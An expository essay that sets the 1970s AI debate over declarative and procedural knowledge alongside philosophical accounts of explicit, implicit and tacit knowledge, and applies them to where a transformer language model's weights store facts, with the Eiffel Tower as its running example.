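# Is the knowledge in neural network weights procedural or declarative?

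## The 1970s dispute over stated and procedural knowledge

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies the forms in which a machine can hold knowledge. Researchers distinguish two broad forms. A declarative representation holds knowledge as statements, which a separate, general process can read and use for many purposes. A procedural representation builds the knowledge into the steps the system carries out, without stating it separately. A railway timetable is declarative, since a clerk can use the same page to plan a journey, count the trains to Lyon or find a misprint. A thermostat is procedural. Its metal strip and switch turn the heating on when the room gets cold, but it contains no statement about temperature.

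In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers chose whether to store a program's knowledge as statements or as procedures, and AI researchers argued at length over the choice. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have brought the question back. They learn to continue text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, during training on a large body of writing. Such a model will answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, although nobody entered that fact into it as a statement. Whether the weights hold anything like statements matters to people who want to correct a model or find out what knowledge it contains. The older dispute is a useful starting point because its participants were fairly exact about what each form was good for.

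### McCarthy's advice taker

The classic argument for storing knowledge as statements is *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), by the American computer scientist John McCarthy. He proposed a program, the advice taker, that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. Earlier programs had also manipulated formulas, but their heuristics, the rules of thumb about what to try next, were written into the program code. McCarthy wanted the heuristics to be sentences too, so that a user could improve the program's behaviour just by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of the program or of what it already held. He said that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

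He set two ways of instructing a machine side by side. Programmers mostly use imperative sentences, that is, commands. People instructing other people mostly use declarative sentences that describe the situation, with a few commands to say what they want. McCarthy credited imperatives with two advantages: a procedure in that form is already laid out, so the machine carries it out faster, and the instructor can start with a machine in a basic state without assuming any previous knowledge in it. His list for declaratives was longer:

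- The machine can take advantage of previous knowledge.
- Declarative sentences have logical consequences, and a designer can arrange for the simpler ones to be available to the machine.
- Their meaning depends much less on their order than the meaning of commands does, which makes afterthoughts easier.
- Their effect depends less on the previous state of the system, so the instructor needs to know less about that state.

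McCarthy also considered machines that learn by trying out arbitrary behaviours, which a designer might encode as nerve nets (the neural networks of the time), Turing machines or ordinary programs. He objected that interesting behaviours are extremely rare in such encodings. He thought it a more important difficulty that a small change of behaviour, which a person can describe in a few abstract words, has no simple representation in them. He therefore concentrated on language, on the principle that before a program can learn something "it must first be capable of being told it". He also mentioned a case that points the other way. Small genetic changes can produce many interesting changes in an animal, and McCarthy admitted that he found it very difficult to see how. His remark about nerve nets is thus a conjecture, which researchers can now test on trained networks.

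The worked example in the paper is a trip to the airport, for which McCarthy wrote sixteen premises. Some give locations, such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home). One makes "at" transitive, so that a car at home is also in the county where the home is. Others state that a person can walk within the home and drive within the county, and one states the goal, want(at(I, airport)). From these the program would deduce that walking leads to the car and driving leads to the airport, and finally do(go(desk, car, walking)), which makes it act. McCarthy thought any machine able to get around as well as a person would already have fourteen of the premises in memory, but he could not yet fully explain how the program would select them from everything else there. He warned that the deduction routine must never run on all of memory, because that would take too long, and said that any intelligence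 the system had would lie in the procedures that choose the premises. His opponents would later challenge him on this point.

### One fact in three forms

A fact of the same kind as McCarthy's "at" premises will serve to compare the forms. Take "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", together with the rule that whatever is in a city is in that city's country. In predicate calculus, the standard notation of formal logic, this takes three sentences:

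```
In(EiffelTower, Paris)
CityOf(Paris, France)
∀x ∀c ∀n  (In(x, c) ∧ CityOf(c, n) → In(x, n))
```

The last line is the rule that for any x, c and n, if x is in c and c is a city of n, then x is in n. A general proof procedure substitutes the tower for x, Paris for c and France for n, and derives In(EiffelTower, France). The lines aren't tied to a particular question, so the same three help to answer which country the tower is in, what is in France, and whether anything is in Paris. A person can add a landmark by writing one more line, without looking at the others. However, the lines don't specify when to use the rule, so with thousands of facts in the store, a general prover may well derive that every café and lamp post in Paris is in France while answering an unrelated question.

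Carl Hewitt of MIT designed his programming language Planner, which he first described in 1969, to deal with this difficulty through what he termed the procedural embedding of knowledge. Terry Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gave sample Planner theorems for a world of toy blocks, and the tower fits the same pattern:

```
(IN EIFFEL-TOWER PARIS)
(CITY-OF PARIS FRANCE)

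(CONSEQUENT (X C N) (IN ?X ?N)
    (GOAL (CITY-OF ?C ?N))
    (GOAL (IN ?X ?C)))
```

The first two lines are plain assertions. The "theorem" below them is a small program labeled with the result it can establish, (IN ?X ?N). If the goal is (IN EIFFEL-TOWER FRANCE), no assertion matches it, so Planner searches an index for theorems whose label fits and runs this one with X standing for the tower and N for France. The program looks for a city in France, finds Paris, and checks that the tower is in Paris, so the goal succeeds. If Lyon comes before Paris in the store, the check fails, and Planner backs up and tries the next city.

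Swapping the two GOAL lines leaves the logical meaning unchanged but can make the program run forever. To answer whether the tower is in Germany, the theorem would first look for any place that contains the tower. After Paris failed, it would call itself to find more such places, and so on without end. The order of the lines therefore carries knowledge about how to use the rule, which the logical sentence cannot express. To include that knowledge, the programmer gives up McCarthy's third advantage, independence of order.

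Planner also offers the antecedent theorem, which runs whenever someone adds a fact. Such a theorem could store "France" as soon as a user enters "Paris". Questions about the country would then need no deduction, but if the user later corrected the city to Rome, "France" would stay in the database until another theorem erased it.

As an ordinary subroutine the same knowledge might look like this:

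```
to find the COUNTRY of x:
    if x is EIFFEL-TOWER, set c to PARIS
    if x is COLOSSEUM, set c to ROME
    if c is PARIS, answer FRANCE
    if c is ROME, answer ITALY
```

The machine reaches the answer in a few fixed steps, without searching. No line contains the rule about cities and countries, which is only implicit in the routine working out the city first and then the country. The routine also cannot list what is in Paris, even though the information is on its first line. If a programmer changes the city on that line to ROME, the country will change too. But another routine, such as one that gives directions, may have its own copy of the fact, which this edit would not update.

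### The case for procedures

Hewitt criticized the uniform proof procedure, a single method of deduction that a program applies to any set of axioms. Resolution, the leading method of this kind, rewrites all the information in one standard form, adds the negation of the desired conclusion and searches for a contradiction. Hewitt objected that the standard form hides the structure of the information. He also distrusted proof by contradiction because the axioms people write for practical subjects are usually inconsistent, so a contradiction may come from the axioms alone and give no support to the conclusion. In Planner, a single implication, "P implies Q", can instead become several instructions. The program can record Q when it learns P, and record that P is false when it learns that Q is false. When its goal is to establish Q, it can try to establish P, and when its goal is to show that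 P is false, it can try to show that Q is false.

Advocates of logic considered it cheating to put procedural knowledge into a prover, though some saw less difference between the two approaches than Hewitt did. Patrick Hayes, who worked on theorem proving at Edinburgh, learned of Planner on a visit to Stanford and urged his colleague Robert Kowalski to take it into account. Kowalski later recalled trying to convince Hewitt that Planner resembled a form of resolution. In 1972 Philippe Roussel implemented Prolog, a language in which the line "x is in n if c is a city of n and x is in c" works both as a logical sentence and as a procedure for answering questions. Whether such a line counts as declarative depends on the process that reads it and how many ways that process can use it.

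Marvin Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, argued against separating factual from procedural knowledge. He wrote that the two had to be "more intimately connected" to explain how fast and how well people think. He proposed representing knowledge in frames, which are data structures for stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party. A frame has slots that start with default values, and it includes information about how to use it and what to do when expectations fail. Minsky argued that nobody had managed to apply a system that keeps propositions apart from general laws of inference to a realistically large set of propositions, and he expected such attempts to keep failing.

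Minsky had several reasons, the first of which was relevance. He thought that for each fact, a system also needs facts about how to use it and when to ignore it. McCarthy's airport program could make the deductions that its axioms implied, but no one could tell it when to make them and when not to. In Minsky's example of crossing a road, a programmer cannot require a machine to prove that no car is coming, because usually no such proof exists. In Planner, the programmer can have the machine make a limited attempt to prove that a car *is* coming and cross if the attempt fails.

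Another objection concerned monotonicity. Adding an axiom to a logical system allows more conclusions and removes none, so a user cannot add information about what the system should refrain from concluding. Minsky used nearness as an example. The rule that A is near C whenever A is near B and B is near C would, if applied without limit, make everything near everything else. A sensible reasoner applies the rule a few times and then stops, but the system he was criticising had no way to include that instruction.

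These arguments are stronger against using classical logic to reason than against storing knowledge as statements. A system could keep its facts as separate sentences and still have a good method for choosing among them. Minsky's MIT colleagues Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert wanted systems to have plenty of explicit knowledge. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* contrasted a "power" strategy, which looks for stronger general methods of search or deduction, with a "knowledge" strategy, which looks for better ways to express and use many particular forms of knowledge. They favoured the second, and held that a problem solver must know explicitly how to use what it knows.

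Goldstein and Papert took their example from language. In "John tickled the girl with the feather" the feather is probably the instrument, while in "John tickled the girl with the funny nose" even a five-year-old takes the nose to be the girl's. Grammar does not settle which reading is right. Goldstein and Papert imagined a procedure attached to the word "tickle" that searches the sentence for a tickler, a person being tickled and an instrument, and that has access to the fact that feathers make good instruments and noses do not. The fact is useful because the procedure can reach it when it has to choose between readings. Minsky and Papert went further in their *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*. They maintained that an intelligent agent must know a good deal about planning, testing and modifying procedures, but need not have this knowledge as overt statements, so long as the equivalent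 is somewhere in the system in an effective form.

### Winograd's trade-offs

Winograd's program SHRDLU, which held typed conversations about a table of toy blocks, ran on a subset of Planner. In his Tokyo lectures, however, he presented logic and programs as opposite extremes, each with drawbacks. He judged representations by their modularity (whether someone can add a fact without worrying about how it connects to the others), generality, efficiency and how natural they were for people to write.

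Predicate calculus does well on the first two counts. Each fact is valid regardless of what else is in the system, and the notation suits any subject. A system that holds "Fido is a dog" and "every dog has an owner" can answer that somebody owns Fido even if no one has recorded who. But Winograd sharply criticized its efficiency, saying that doubling the number of facts squares the running time. At that rate, a problem that takes 100 steps with ten facts takes 10,000 with twenty and 100 million with forty. Systems of this type had usually held fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten.

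A program, by contrast, wastes no time choosing which piece of knowledge to use or when, because the programmer has decided that in advance. A well-structured program can therefore grow large without slowing down, but it can do only what its author planned for. Programs are also often poorly modular, since changing one subroutine can have far-reaching effects on all the others that use it. Planner-like languages lie in between. They work much like ordinary programs when the programmer recommends particular theorems for a goal, and do a general search when the programmer recommends none. Hewitt later moved towards a more procedural view with his "actor" formalism, in which everything is a procedure, including the number 3, which receives messages such as "print yourself" and responds to them. Winograd found the idea uniform and interesting but often less natural than the usual division into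 program and data.

All of these designs concentrated on applying facts that the system had already found. Of the representations that Winograd surveyed, only semantic networks, in which labelled links join concepts such as "Fido" and "dog", concentrated on finding the relevant facts. They followed links outward from two concepts until the paths met, but this search grows explosively as the number of links increases.

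Winograd returned to the subject in a 1975 chapter, "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy". *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), a blog post about the philosopher Jason Stanley's reading of the chapter, reproduces several of its arguments for procedures. Winograd thought it natural to describe a robot's handling of blocks as programs, and he saw the same advantage in deductive tasks such as playing games or proving geometry theorems. He also thought that second-order knowledge, meaning knowledge about how to use other knowledge, could in theory be stated declaratively but was extremely difficult to state outside a particular process of reasoning. However, a reviewer of *Representation and Understanding*, the collection that contained the chapter, described the chapter's second half as an attempt at synthesis, in which frames form a hierarchy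 from general to specific and procedures are attached to the objects in it.

### Four tests

The advantages claimed in this dispute for storing knowledge as statements reduce to four properties. We can ask whether any system has these properties, including one whose knowledge no programmer wrote.

Separability is Winograd's modularity applied to single items, meaning that a person can pick out each piece of knowledge and treat it separately from the others. In the logical version of the tower example, every piece of knowledge is separable. The subroutine is partly separable, because it has a separate line for the tower's city but no line for the rule about countries.

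A person can add or correct one piece of knowledge in McCarthy's advice taker by stating it, without knowing how the system works inside. This requires more than separability. A programmer who has read the subroutine can change the tower's location to Rome by editing one line, but a user who knows only that the tower has moved cannot.

Another property is reusability, meaning that one stored piece of knowledge serves tasks it was not stored for, including drawing conclusions from it. McCarthy's first two points in favour of declaratives describe this property, as does Winograd's generality. Early programs could have it within narrow limits. Winograd's lectures describe SIR, a question-answering system that Bertram Raphael built in the 1960s. A user could tell SIR in English that a nostril is part of a nose, a nose is part of a person, a professor is a teacher and a teacher is a person. If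 the user then asked whether a nostril is part of a professor, SIR would answer "yes". But when an answer needed more than one type of relation, special parts of the program had to combine the facts. So even if users can add facts freely, a program may draw only the kinds of conclusions that somebody programmed it to draw.

Inspectability means that a person can find out what a system knows by examining it. Winograd used ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist, to show that behaviour alone is a poor guide. ELIZA answered any input containing "mother" with "Tell me more about your family", and people read into such replies an understanding it lacked. Winograd described a different check for MARGIE, a program that turned sentences into internal structures, in which a scientist looks at the structures and judges whether they reflect a correct understanding.

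Such a check is easier when the structures are explicit. In *Dimensions of Representation*, Bobrow (1975) compared several encodings of one picture, a black square standing on its corner. One encoding contains the entry "SIZE 4". Another is a grid of ones and zeros, in which the size is implicit and a reader has to work it out from the pattern. Minsky was more pessimistic about numbers in general. He argued that the output of a quantitative mechanism may be good enough for an immediate decision but has too little structure for further analysis: "A Number cannot reflect the considerations that formed it." He and McCarthy disagreed about logic, but neither expected much from systems whose knowledge lay in a mass of adjusted numbers.

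### The parts of a transformer language model

A transformer language model, which predicts how a text continues, is such a system. The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the text.

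A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions: at each position the model computes how relevant the earlier positions are and adds in a mixture of what they hold. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", this step can bring information about "Eiffel" and "Tower" to the position of the final "in". The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then processes each position on its own. In its simplest form it computes

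MLP(*x*) = *W*₂ · *f*(*W*₁ · *x*)

where *x* is the vector at that position, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are large tables of numbers, and *f* is a simple function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The model adds the result to *x*. After the last layer it converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. To write a longer answer, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

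The weights are the entries in *W*₁ and *W*₂, together with the corresponding tables in attention and elsewhere. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they don't change with the input. The vectors and other intermediate results are activations, temporary numbers that the network computes for each input.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as examples of helpful answers, and normally adjusts the same weights.

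The context is the text the model is given as its current input, including the conversation so far. If a user writes that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome in a certain novel, the model can use that statement as long as it remains in the context, without any change to its weights. If the context doesn't give the tower's location and the model answers "Paris", the answer comes from the weights.

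## Explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge in a network

If a language model answers "Paris" from its weights when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, those weights must differ somehow from the weights of a model that would answer "Rome", but they need not contain a statement about the Eiffel Tower. As Cummins recalled in *Inexplicit Information* (1986), programmers stopped arguing in general terms about procedures and statements because everyone decided that the choice depended on what was convenient for the job, and in 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his colleagues never to talk about it again. They could drop the matter because they had written their systems and knew which form they had chosen. Nobody chose a form for the knowledge in a trained network, so researchers have to find out what form it takes.

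Philosophers ignored McDermott's advice. Between them they drew four distinctions that help here, although writers on language models often treat them as one.

### Four distinctions

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A person who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris knows a fact, while a person who knows how to ride a bicycle has a skill. Ryle argued against the idea that a skilled performer first consults a proposition about what to do and then acts on it. Consulting a proposition is itself something people do well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting a further proposition, nobody could ever start acting. He gave the example of a boy learning chess, who may pick up the rules by watching other people play and follow them without being able to recite them.

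Ryle distinguished what people can do from what they know to be true. Programmers distinguish procedural from declarative storage by the form in which a system holds something, and the two distinctions don't line up. The subroutine in the previous section stored a fact about the tower as a step in a procedure. McCarthy wanted his program to exercise a practical ability, getting someone to the airport, by reasoning from sentences. Cummins gives a case where one piece of expertise can take either form. Most people believe that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and when the toaster fails they reason from this belief to checking the plug. A repairer just follows the rule "if it doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". The repairer is faster, and will make different sorts of mistakes from other people.

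Ryle's regress still matters for storage, because a written rule does nothing until something applies it. Steiner (2005) points out in *Mental Explicitness* that even Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the leading defenders of the view that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols, accepted that a machine must have some of its rules built in. Every declarative system therefore depends on a procedural one, so it would be no surprise to find a lot of procedure in a neural network. The remaining question is whether the network also contains anything for the procedure to read.

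The distinction between explicit and implicit information is harder to pin down. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh tried to define it in "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990). Steiner reports that Kirsh began with four properties of words on a page: each word has a location, keeps its meaning when moved, means something definite, and gives its meaning directly to anyone who knows the language. Kirsh doubted that information in a mind needs these properties, and instead proposed conditions on how a system uses symbols. The system must be able to separate the symbols easily, identify each one immediately, and read it in a time that doesn't grow with the size of the task. "Explicitness really concerns how quickly information can be accessed", he wrote. In a later article he compared the numeral 5 with the expression "the fifth root of 3125". Both refer to the same number, but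 a reader has to do some work to get it from the second. Someone who has memorised the powers of five does less work, so explicitness also depends on the reader.

The philosopher Andy Clark took this further and proposed two scales, one for how easily a system can use a piece of information and one for how many ways it can use it. By that standard, a fact can be explicit in a network's weights even if it isn't stored separately there. Steiner thinks this confuses whether information is accessible with whether it is present. He calls a content explicit only while a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content is active. Structures may share parts, but if exactly the same parts carry many contents at once, he counts none of those contents as explicit. His standard example is knowledge in connection weights, which he says can still influence what the system does. So Clark and Steiner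 could agree on every detail of a network and still disagree about whether its knowledge is explicit. Steiner's measure is close to what the previous section called separability, and Clark's is close to reusability, so it is clearer to ask about those two properties directly.

The last distinction is between dispositional and occurrent belief. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because they hold it even while asleep. A judgement that France has won more medals than Australia is occurrent when the person is actively making it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) places dispositional attitudes in a network's weights and occurrent ones in its activations. He needs the distinction because he wants researchers to build systems that log an AI's attitudes over time. He also broadens the notion of an attitude to cover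 simple devices, so he can say that a thermostat represents the temperature without claiming that it has a mind.

For language models, Chalmers's placement needs a qualification. The software that runs a model usually saves the activations for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a long conversation begins with the remark about the novel that puts the tower in Rome, that information can stay in the saved activations while the model writes thousands of tokens about something else. Until a later question makes attention draw on it, the information is idle, much like the sleeper's belief. The distinction between weights and activations therefore corresponds more closely to the distinction between information from training and information from the context than to the distinction between idle and active information.

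Knowledge can be dispositional without being procedural. For example, an unread card in a filing cabinet contains a statement, but its influence on the office is only dispositional, because it depends on someone reading the card.

### A chess program that brings its queen out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing at any level of the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Cummins described several ways a program might come to play like this. The table lists four of them below a plainly declarative version added for comparison.

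| Why the queen comes out early | Does memory hold a statement of the policy? | Does a statement appear during play? |
|---|---|---|
| A general planner reads "the queen should come out early" in memory | Yes | Yes |
| A rule makes the program adopt the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece in certain conditions, which usually arise early | No | Yes, "deploy the queen" |
| The program contains the instruction "if it is early, deploy the queen" | No | No |
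| The program considers its pieces from the lowest-rated up and accepts only aggressive moves, so it reaches the queen too soon | No | No |
| Good opponents exploit the program's tactics until only the queen can protect its knights | No | No |

The third row looks declarative, since a programmer could point to the line of code. Cummins denies that this line gives the program a belief. The program executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. For Cummins, a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand is at least available as a premise, but the instruction about the queen is neither available as a premise nor open to revision. Cummins also answers the objection that the code is stored on a disk inside the computer. The interpreter, the separate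 software that runs the chess program, reads the code, and the chess program does not. Similarly, the software that multiplies a language model's weights reads them from a file, and the model does not look anything up in that file.

In the last row, part of the policy lies outside the machine. Cummins compares it with directions to his house that give only turns and landmarks, such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". The directions lead to the house, but nobody could work out the address from them without a map. A language model that gives correct answers only because the questions contain clues would be similar.

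Dennett's chess program does not fit well under Ryle's headings, because bringing the queen out early is not a skill and the program does not possess any truth about queens. As for storage, the policy is procedural in the table's third and fourth rows and partly outside the program in the fifth. By Kirsh's measure the policy is fully implicit, because the program cannot extract it at all, and the rival designer did so only by watching games. Every version of the program is disposed to move the queen early, but only the first has anything like a dispositional belief.

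The second row matters most for neural networks. It describes a system that stores no statement but produces one while it runs. A network might do the same if its weights contain no statements but its activations briefly work like one. Finding "the tower is in Paris" in the activations would therefore not be enough to show that the weights store it in that form.

### What a stored statement would have to be

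The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave a formulation that researchers can use as a test. He called it the knowledge representation hypothesis, and Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, reproduces it. Smith described the hypothesis as a claim about any intelligent process in a machine. Such a process will contain structural ingredients that meet two conditions:

- Outside observers naturally take these ingredients to represent, as propositions, the knowledge that the whole process shows.
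- Whatever observers make of them, the same ingredients play a causal and essential part in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge.

Each condition is easy to meet without the other. Anyone can read the comment "get the queen out early" in a program's source code, but the computer skips comments, so adding it doesn't change the play. The order in which the fourth program considers its pieces does affect the play, but nobody would naturally read it as a statement about queens. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, the thesis from which the hypothesis comes, Smith (1982) argued that what symbols stand for and what behaviour they cause need separate analyses before they can be properly related.

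Evidence about networks comes in the same two kinds. Some researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations, to learn whether an observer can find a given content there. Others alter the weights or activations and watch how the answers change, to learn which parts cause them. To support Smith's hypothesis for a particular fact, the same parts have to pass both tests. The word "naturally" in the first condition leaves some room for dispute, because an observer who needs thousands of labelled examples to find a statement in a list of numbers has done a lot of decoding, and Smith does not specify how much is too much.

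Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, thought that much of the argument about forms was not about knowledge. In *The Knowledge Level* (1982) he described a machine as an agent that has goals, can perform certain actions and knows certain things. One law governs its behaviour at this level of description: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is then whatever an observer has to ascribe to the agent to predict its behaviour by this law. Knowledge has no parts at this level, such as sentences or links between them. Those belong to the symbol level below, where a representation gives the agent access to a body of knowledge.

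On this view, the logical and Planner versions of the tower example contain the same knowledge to the extent that they lead to the same answers, and they differ in notation. Likewise, a network would know where the tower is if it behaved like an agent that knew. "Procedural" and "declarative" would describe how its knowledge is written down, as "Roman" and "Arabic" describe how a number is written, so the knowledge itself would not really be either one.

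Newell considered the symbol level important. In 1976 he and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, the hypothesis behind what Spitzer, in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, calls the standard view in cognitive science. So under Newell's argument the question of this report remains, but it applies at the symbol level. Properties such as separability and reusability belong to the notation, and they have practical effects. Two systems may give identical answers, but correcting one answer in each may also change related answers in one system and damage unrelated answers in the other. Newell's law also assumes that the agent draws on everything it knows. If a system answers a question in one wording and fails on the same question in another, an observer cannot ascribe a stable body of knowledge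 to it.

### Ramsey, Stich and Garon against beliefs in weights

In the 1980s many psychologists built small neural networks as models of the mind, an approach known as connectionism. Ramsey, Stich and Garon drew a drastic conclusion from one class of these models in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). If the models were right about human memory, they argued, then people have no beliefs. This is a form of eliminativism, the position that beliefs and desires do not exist, just as chemists came to hold that phlogiston does not. The argument has five steps:

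1. Everyday psychology is a theory, and beliefs are things that the theory posits to explain what people do.
2. According to the theory, beliefs have what the three philosophers call propositional modularity. Frances Egan quotes their definition in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*: beliefs are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other attitudes and, in the end, behaviour.
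3. In a network that stores its information across all its weights, no discrete state corresponds to any one proposition.
4. So if a network of this kind is the correct model of human memory, nothing in human memory fits the theory's description of a belief.
5. The mismatch is so deep that we should conclude that there are no beliefs, rather than that we were wrong about some of their features.

They defended the second step with examples. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the weekend at the village hotel and came home on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has shut for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. In everyday psychology it makes sense to suppose that he reasoned from his belief about the hotel, and that his belief about the train, though he had it all along, played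 no part.

For the third step they trained two networks. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They gave it 16 simple propositions, such as "dogs have fur", each coded as a string of 16 ones and zeros, half for the subject and half for the predicate. They trained it until the output was close to one for the true propositions and close to zero for the false ones. Network B learned the same 16 propositions and a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differ in many places, so comparing them doesn't reveal a particular place where B stores the extra proposition.

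Every input unit connects to all four hidden units, and every hidden unit connects to the output. Any question about dogs uses many of these 68 connections, and a connection that helps with "dogs have fur" also helps with every other proposition whose code contains the same digit. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition, and not another, caused a given answer. In such a system, we could not single out Clouseau's belief about the hotel, rather than the one about the train, as the cause of his conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues also argued that countless different networks could store "dogs have fur" with nothing in common that a connectionist theory could describe, whereas everyday psychology treats everyone who believes a proposition as alike in a way that matters for explanation.

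A shorter version of the argument concerns the networks themselves. Beliefs have to be separate causes, and distributed weights contain none, so a network with distributed weights has no beliefs. Critics have attacked nearly every step of the original argument, and several of their objections also apply to this version.

Some philosophers reject the second step. Egan defends a minimal reading of everyday psychology, on which talking about beliefs commits people to very little about how the brain is organised. Clark tried to save the causal role of beliefs with a position he called "dog-legged realism", which relies on what an agent would have done without the belief. Stich thought the proposal clever but did not accept it. This dispute about ordinary speech matters little to someone who wants to correct a machine, because changing one item without disturbing the rest requires separate causes,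 even if "belief" does not.

Ramsey and colleagues anticipated an objection to the third step, that beliefs might be patterns of activation in the hidden units. They answered that these patterns come and go, while a belief lasts when its owner is thinking about something else. They also argued that a belief could not be the network's standing disposition to produce a certain pattern, because such dispositions are not discrete, causally active states of the required kind. This is the distinction between dispositional and occurrent states again. Activation patterns are distinct from one another but temporary, while the weights last but have no obvious divisions. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that someone might one day find hidden divisions in the weights, but said that nobody had yet given a reason to expect any.

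Ramsey and colleagues' experiment is weak support for a general claim about weights. Training can produce different weights even from identical material, so a difference between networks A and B cannot show how either is organised inside. Testing that would require changing one network and seeing which of its answers changed. Four hidden units also leave hardly any room for separate storage, so the 16 propositions had to share weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and training may or may not lead it to store some facts separately. The experiment does show that a network can store propositions with no separable parts, so correct answers alone are not evidence of separate parts.

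Stich later gave up the fifth step as well. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he argued that we can't infer "there are no beliefs" from "our theory of beliefs is badly wrong" without a theory of reference, and that there is no settled way to choose one.

### Davies's middle category

The British philosopher Martin Davies looked for something between a stated rule and behaviour that only accords with a rule. He set out his account in a 1990 article on rules in connectionist networks, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) applies it to language models. At one extreme is explicit knowledge, such as an entry in a database that a program retrieves and uses. At the other is conformity, in which the system's answers merely fit the rule. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and to the rule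 that slitted pupils mean a cat, while its inner workings follow neither.

Davies called the category in between tacit knowledge. The rule is written nowhere, but a single internal cause lies behind all the behaviour that the rule describes. He set three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must be about something.
- **Causal systematicity.** If several transitions from input to output form a pattern, there must be one component inside the system that acts as "a causal common factor" for all of them.
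- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that belong together must share some physical property that makes the system send them through that component. ("Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.)

Budding illustrates these with two possible toy networks that complete sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". The first has memorised each sentence separately. The second sends every sentence about the Eiffel Tower through one component and every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate through another. The two could give exactly the same answers, but interfering with a component in the second network changes all the answers about one landmark together, while each interference in the first affects a single sentence.

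The idea goes back to Gareth Evans, who imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences. A speaker who had learned each sentence whole and a speaker who had learned the twenty words would understand the same sentences, but they would differ in how they learn and forget. If the second speaker forgot one name, they would lose all ten sentences containing it. A researcher can therefore intervene to answer W. V. Quine's question of how anyone could tell which of several rules guides a speaker when all of them fit the behaviour.

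Davies thought that connectionist networks with distributed representations fail his third condition. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for "coffee" wherever it occurs, but in the networks he was considering, the pattern of activity for "coffee" varies with context, for example between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all inputs about coffee, nothing guarantees that they all engage the same component, and without a common component there is no tacit knowledge.

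Budding accepts Davies's first two conditions and loosens the third. She thinks it is enough for a network to map inputs with similar meanings to nearby regions of its vector space, which she says the embedding layer does when it first turns tokens into vectors. Nearby inputs will then tend to go through the same processing. As evidence, she cites experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of a single MLP layer so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The edit carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated answers unchanged. She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, and concedes that other researchers got comparable results by editing layers where Meng's method had not located the fact.

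### How well Budding's premises hold

Her first premise, that a language model's inputs and outputs are about things, is hard to dispute but adds little to her argument, because the text in a printed phrase book is also about things.

It is less clear that a network meets the loosened third condition. Words of similar meaning have vectors that lie close together, but they may not belong together in Davies's sense. "Eiffel Tower" and "Brandenburg Gate" are both famous European landmarks, so their vectors should be fairly close, but a network with tacit knowledge of where they stand must send them through different components. It must also send "the iron tower built for the 1889 World's Fair" through the same component as "Eiffel Tower", though the two phrases share few words.

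The embedding layer is also an odd place to look for this grouping. In a transformer, it gives a token the same vector in every sentence, apart from any signal that marks its position. "Coffee" therefore starts out identical in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so Davies's strict condition holds at this stage. Attention adds the context afterwards, and any grouping of different wordings under one fact has to happen in those later layers. Budding could move her condition there, but it would then be a claim about what training had produced, and she could no longer establish it from the network's design. Her evidence that similar inputs are processed alike would be the editing experiments, which are also her evidence for causal systematicity.

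So Budding's case rests mainly on the edits. An edit that changes the model's response to every paraphrase shows that all the paraphrases pass through the edited point, but not that the model's original knowledge was there. Similarly, a false notice pasted over a station's departure board would mislead every passenger without showing where the railway keeps its timetable. The concession about other layers makes this worry serious. Budding suggests that a common cause might be spread over several layers. This is possible, but if researchers can neither locate such a cause nor rule it out, they have little to test.

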